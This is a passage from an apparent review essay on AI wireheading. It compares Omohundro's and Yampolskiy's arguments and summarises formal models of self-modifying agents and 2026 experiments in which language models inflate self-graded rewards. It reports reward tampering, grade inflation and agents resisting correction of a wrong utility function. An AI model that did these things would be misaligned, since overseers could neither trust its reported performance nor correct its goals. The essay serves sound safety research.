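The evidence for this is thin. Yampolskiy cites research by Kanazawa and Hellberg (2010) that found more intelligent people were more likely to experiment with drugs, and says it directly supports his explanation. But trying a drug is different from giving up everything else for it, and the finding does not show that those people lacked goals. People with strong commitments also become addicted, sometimes to prescribed painkillers. Such patients took the drug for a good reason but misjudged what it would do. Their case illustrates Yampolskiy's first argument better than this one, and it shows how a mistaken change can lead to wireheading when it acts on the reward system itself.

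If the explanation is correct, it supports Omohundro's claim. His chess machine has one explicit goal and would not trade it for anything, so by Yampolskiy's standard it should be immune to wireheading. The explanation gives more reason to worry about a machine that has vague goals, or one that can finish its task and have nothing left to do.

Omohundro had already offered a different explanation, which Yampolskiy does not discuss. Yampolskiy quotes the chess example at length but stops just before the paragraph in which Omohundro asks why humans are vulnerable and describes a capable, evolved machine that values its counter. Such a machine would wirehead, and would be right to by its own standard. The quotation does include the condition that the machine must represent chess and winning correctly, and Yampolskiy elsewhere distinguishes goals from proxies.

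### Where the premises part

| Question | Omohundro | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| What is utility about? | The world, if the agent represents its true goal | Ideally the world, but it is not obvious how to arrange this |
| How good is the agent's foresight? | Good enough to see that a fake would not serve its goal | Never perfect, so some changes will go wrong |
| How would wireheading come about? | By a choice, which the agent has reason to reject | Mainly by mistake, though perhaps by choice |
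| What time span matters? | The decision at hand, with all its expected effects | The whole series of decisions the agent makes |
| Why do people wirehead? | They can manipulate an evolved signal of what they want | They lack a fixed goal |

Yampolskiy and Omohundro are closer on what utility is about than Yampolskiy's vocabulary suggests. Yampolskiy uses "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably, which makes it harder to see that Omohundro's protection applies only when an agent values something beyond its reward. But he agrees with Omohundro that a machine should value a state of the world instead of a proxy, and Omohundro does not explain how to build such a machine.

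A deeper difference is the time span each considers. Omohundro explains why an agent with the right kind of goal would refuse an opportunity to wirehead if it recognised one, while Yampolskiy asks what happens over a long series of changes, most of which the agent makes for other reasons. Both can be right, because an agent could refuse every counterfeit it recognised and still corrupt its goal with an upgrade meant to improve its chess.

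## Later theory and experiments, 2014 to 2026

Most later writers discussed only one of the two arguments. In his introduction to *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the book version of the 2014 journal issue, Müller gave each author a few lines. He mentioned Omohundro's warning that a chess program could end up robbing banks for resources, and Yampolskiy's question of how to stop agents from finding easy but useless ways to satisfy themselves. He did not mention that Yampolskiy disputes Omohundro.

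*AI prediction case study 5*, by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, assesses Omohundro's argument but not Yampolskiy's, and does not discuss counterfeit utility. The three think it nearly certain that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives Omohundro describes, but that further assumptions are needed to show that it very probably would. Humans, for instance, are intelligent, but many of them make no effort to become more rational. An AI that did not yet maximise expected utility might also decide against starting, because it could permanently lose some of its values. They think an AI that understands itself poorly is more likely to be cautious in this way, whereas in Yampolskiy's argument limited self-knowledge leads to mistakes.

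Tomasik's (2014) essay on wireheading reaches a conclusion close to Omohundro's, though it mentions neither Omohundro nor Yampolskiy. He argues that an AI that cares about the outside world will generally not wirehead, because it will either be too stupid to know how or clever enough to see that wireheading would be worse by its present values. He allows that it might wirehead by accident, if it adopted a false belief or failed to notice that a change would corrupt its goals. He doesn't estimate how often this would happen, and says he is unsure of his conclusion.

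Yampolskiy returned to the subject in a 2020 paper with James Miller and Olle Häggström on changes of goal that an agent's present utility function favours. Citing his 2014 article, they call wireheading a real concern but say that it contradicts the principle that an agent judges a new goal by its old one. They conclude that if an AI neglects its task to raise its own score, people were mistaken about its goal, which was always to maximise the score. Omohundro had said the same of his evolved chess machine. This conclusion makes it unlikely that an agent would knowingly swap its goal for an easier one, as Yampolskiy had earlier suggested it might. It does not address his argument from error, because an agent can judge a change by its old goal and still judge wrongly.

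### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Tomasik thought that wireheading depended on whether an agent evaluates an action with the utility function it has before acting or the one it will have afterwards. Everitt and colleagues built a similar distinction into a mathematical model, which they used to find out when Omohundro's argument for goal preservation holds. At each step, their agent acts on the world and also chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. It can always choose to stay as it is. They compare three kinds of agent:

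- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts how its modified self would behave.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is that reward. The designer hopes it will look for good moves. But because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

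Some invented figures show how each agent would value this. Suppose honest play earns an average reward of 0.6 a step, and an agent whose utility is fixed at 1 plays carelessly and earns 0.1. Each step counts for 90% of the one before, so a utility of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Counting from the step after the decision, the values are:

| Agent | Keep playing | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
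| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, because it counts the 1s that its new function would return. No policy can score higher, so this is its best choice however well it could play chess. Afterwards it only has to make sure nobody changes the function back. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might care only about its own survival and be hard to stop, although it might also not mind being shut down. They reserve the word "wireheading" for tampering with evidence or reward that comes from outside the agent, but Yampolskiy's broader use covers this case too.

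The ignorant agent has no reason to type the command or to avoid it. It may damage itself by accident, because it does not realise that the change would affect its play. The realistic agent sees that the change would make its future self stop trying to win, so it leaves the function alone.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by its original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Hibbard's earlier proposition assumed that the agent leaves itself unchanged whenever two options tie, but the new theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

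The authors say it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since they measure performance by the very quantity that a realistic agent maximises. The theorem is useful mainly because it makes Omohundro's conditions exact. It also relies on several idealisations:

- The agent always takes the best option available.
- It knows how each modification would change its behaviour.
- Its beliefs about the world do not depend on how it has modified itself, and its utility function neither rewards nor punishes modification.
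- Nobody else alters the agent.

The model also lets the agent make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, but it makes the guarantee stronger, because the agent stays safe even when no modification is ruled out. Yampolskiy mainly objects to the assumption that the agent knows how each modification would change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

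Even under these assumptions, the theorem protects only the utility function. In the chess example, a realistic agent would not set its utility to 1, but it might reprogram the chessboard to send high rewards when it was losing. The paper notes this in a footnote and refers to Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

In a companion paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter accept Hibbard's case that an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world does not wirehead, because the reward plays no part in its calculations. But they add that the difficulty is specifying its utility function. They propose agents that would try to learn the true function from the reward signal.

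Realistic agents have other drawbacks. If the designers give one the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove useful habits from its own program. An agent usually has to try some actions that look inferior, or it may never discover that its picture of the world is wrong. Trying them lowers its expected utility, so a realistic agent might modify itself to stop, even though its goal would stay the same.

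In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler reject the premise that rationality favours keeping one's goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to do what its goals require, because it no longer has that goal. This claim about what rationality demands does not refute the theorem, because Everitt and colleagues define the realistic agent as one that counts future losses under its present goal, even though it may not have that goal when the losses arrive. An agent built differently might not count those losses.

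### Which errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the same model and dropped the assumption that the agent is perfect. They cite Omohundro on goal preservation but mention Yampolskiy only on the difficulty of confining an AI. They considered four imperfections, each limited in size:

| Imperfection | Can the possible loss grow over time? |
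|---|---|
| The agent does not always choose the best action | Yes, exponentially |
| Its utility function is slightly wrong | No |
| Its beliefs about the world are slightly wrong | No |
| It discounts the future too steeply | No |

The loss here is how much less utility the agent gets from a given time onwards than it could still have got. It is measured as of that time, so it does not shrink merely because it lies far in the agent's future.

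Suppose an agent's choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. A loss of L that begins *n* steps from now is worth only γⁿL to the agent today. It can therefore accept any change for which γⁿL is no more than ε, which means that the later loss can be as large as

L = ε / γⁿ

until it reaches everything the agent could have gained. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the most it can gain is 10. If ε is 0.1, the limits are:

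| Steps from now | Largest loss if it can modify itself | Largest loss if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| 44 | 10 | 0.1 |

An agent that tolerates a loss of 1% of its possible utility today could therefore install a program that achieves nothing from step 44 onwards. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and the same tolerance, the loss could not become total until step 459. Tětek and colleagues show that the limit is nearly exact by constructing an agent that comes within a factor of γ of it.

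The agent never gives up more than 0.1 by its own discounted standard, which is a small loss. The danger is to people who care about the distant future as much as the near future and gave the agent a discount rate only to make its calculations manageable.

Errors of knowledge behave differently. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function will not adopt a program that does worse by that function. Its later selves therefore keep making the best choices by the same function, so the loss does not build up, though it can still be substantial. With γ = 0.9, a utility function that is off by up to 0.01 at each step could reduce the agent's total utility by 0.2 out of 10. For beliefs that are off by up to one percentage point, the loss is at most about 1.65.

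This partly supports Yampolskiy. He was right that even a very nearly rational agent can lose its original goal by modifying itself. But he attributed the danger to poor prediction, and in this model inaccurate beliefs about the world do not make the loss grow.

The comparison is not exact, because the agents with inaccurate beliefs still know precisely what program they are installing, while Yampolskiy's agent may not. If it misunderstood a rewrite, it would choose a worse program than it could have, which arguably counts as imperfect choice, where losses can grow. Tětek and colleagues also limit the size of each error and leave errors that vary at random for future work, whereas Yampolskiy's 99% figure specifies only how often errors happen.

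Their results describe the worst case and rest on the assumption that nobody can correct the agent. They do not show that every agent that chooses imperfectly will deteriorate, or will do so this fast. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. Nor do they show that the agent would wirehead, since a program that achieves nothing by the old standard could be pursuing almost anything.

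### The cost of thinking ahead

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues say the argument that an agent would refuse to wirehead if it judged the change by its present goals is valid in the abstract. But they agree with Yampolskiy that it is not entirely convincing, and they ask what it would take to build an agent that reasons this way.

An agent that judges actions by its present goals has to predict the state of the world that each action would bring about, and then score that state. This takes far more computation than learning from experience which situations tend to be followed by reward, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. An AI would also have to decide which lines of thought to pursue, and it might be hopelessly slow if it had to model the world before each of those decisions. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent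 uses what it has learned about reward to direct its thoughts, and uses prediction to approve its actions, including any change to itself. They conclude that stopping an agent from hacking its own motivation seems possible in principle but may be prohibitively difficult in practice.

Herd and colleagues also find that fixing an agent's goals in its code stops them from drifting but leaves the agent more exposed to the ontological crises that Yampolskiy described. People may be partly protected from such crises because the things they pursue for the sake of a larger goal become valuable in themselves. For example, someone who loses their religious faith may go on helping the poor. But the researchers think that a motivation system like ours would be more open to wireheading.

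This objection differs from Yampolskiy's argument about trillions of decisions. The agent may be able to judge a change correctly by working through the consequences, but lack the resources to do so every time.

### Experiments on trained systems

Omohundro and Yampolskiy both expected an agent that values its reward signal to wirehead if it could. Two recent experiments train systems on rewards that the systems can produce themselves, so the results are mainly relevant to this shared expectation.

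In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

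When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. The models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade did not affect the reward, and by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so roughly 0.37 of the excess came from control over the reward. The excess was only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can fake its reward without abandoning the task.

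Africa and Ting prove that faking is the best policy in this situation, provided that a perfect grade is always available and honest work always gets a lower one. The experiment tests whether training leads a model to that policy. It doesn't test whether a system that values good summaries would refuse to inflate its grades, because the training rewarded only the grade. The models also didn't need to foresee anything, because the training method works by making well-rewarded outputs more likely.

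In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied a case in which giving up the task was not the best policy. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and a smaller one for reducing three artificial needs. These were needs to see new things, pick up objects and open doors, and they grew over time. The agent could gain at most 0.75 in total from reducing them, because that was the amount of need it started with. In some runs, Metoyer also gave it an action that reset all three needs to zero.

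The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second grid world, it learned the task in all 20 runs without the action and in none of the 20 with it. Yet an agent that used the reset once or twice and then reached the goal could earn a reward of at least 1.46, about twice what it could earn without reaching the goal. Metoyer checked this on 200 sample layouts.

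The failed agents' choices stayed close to random. They pressed the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing entirely at random. This was enough to keep their needs low and collect at least 93% of the reward available from satisfying them. Metoyer therefore says that the agents failed to learn the task, not that they learned to tamper. One possible reason for the failure is that frequent small rewards from the reset masked the rare reward for reaching the goal, but the study did not test this.

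Omohundro's argument applies to agents that recognize what is in their interest, and these agents did not. The result fits Yampolskiy's more general premise that a real system can fail by its own standard, but it is not evidence for his specific claim about self-modification, because the agents reset an input to their reward and never predicted the effects of rewriting themselves.

In one version of the first grid world, a small penalty for using the reset solved the problem. The agent learned the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per use, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.
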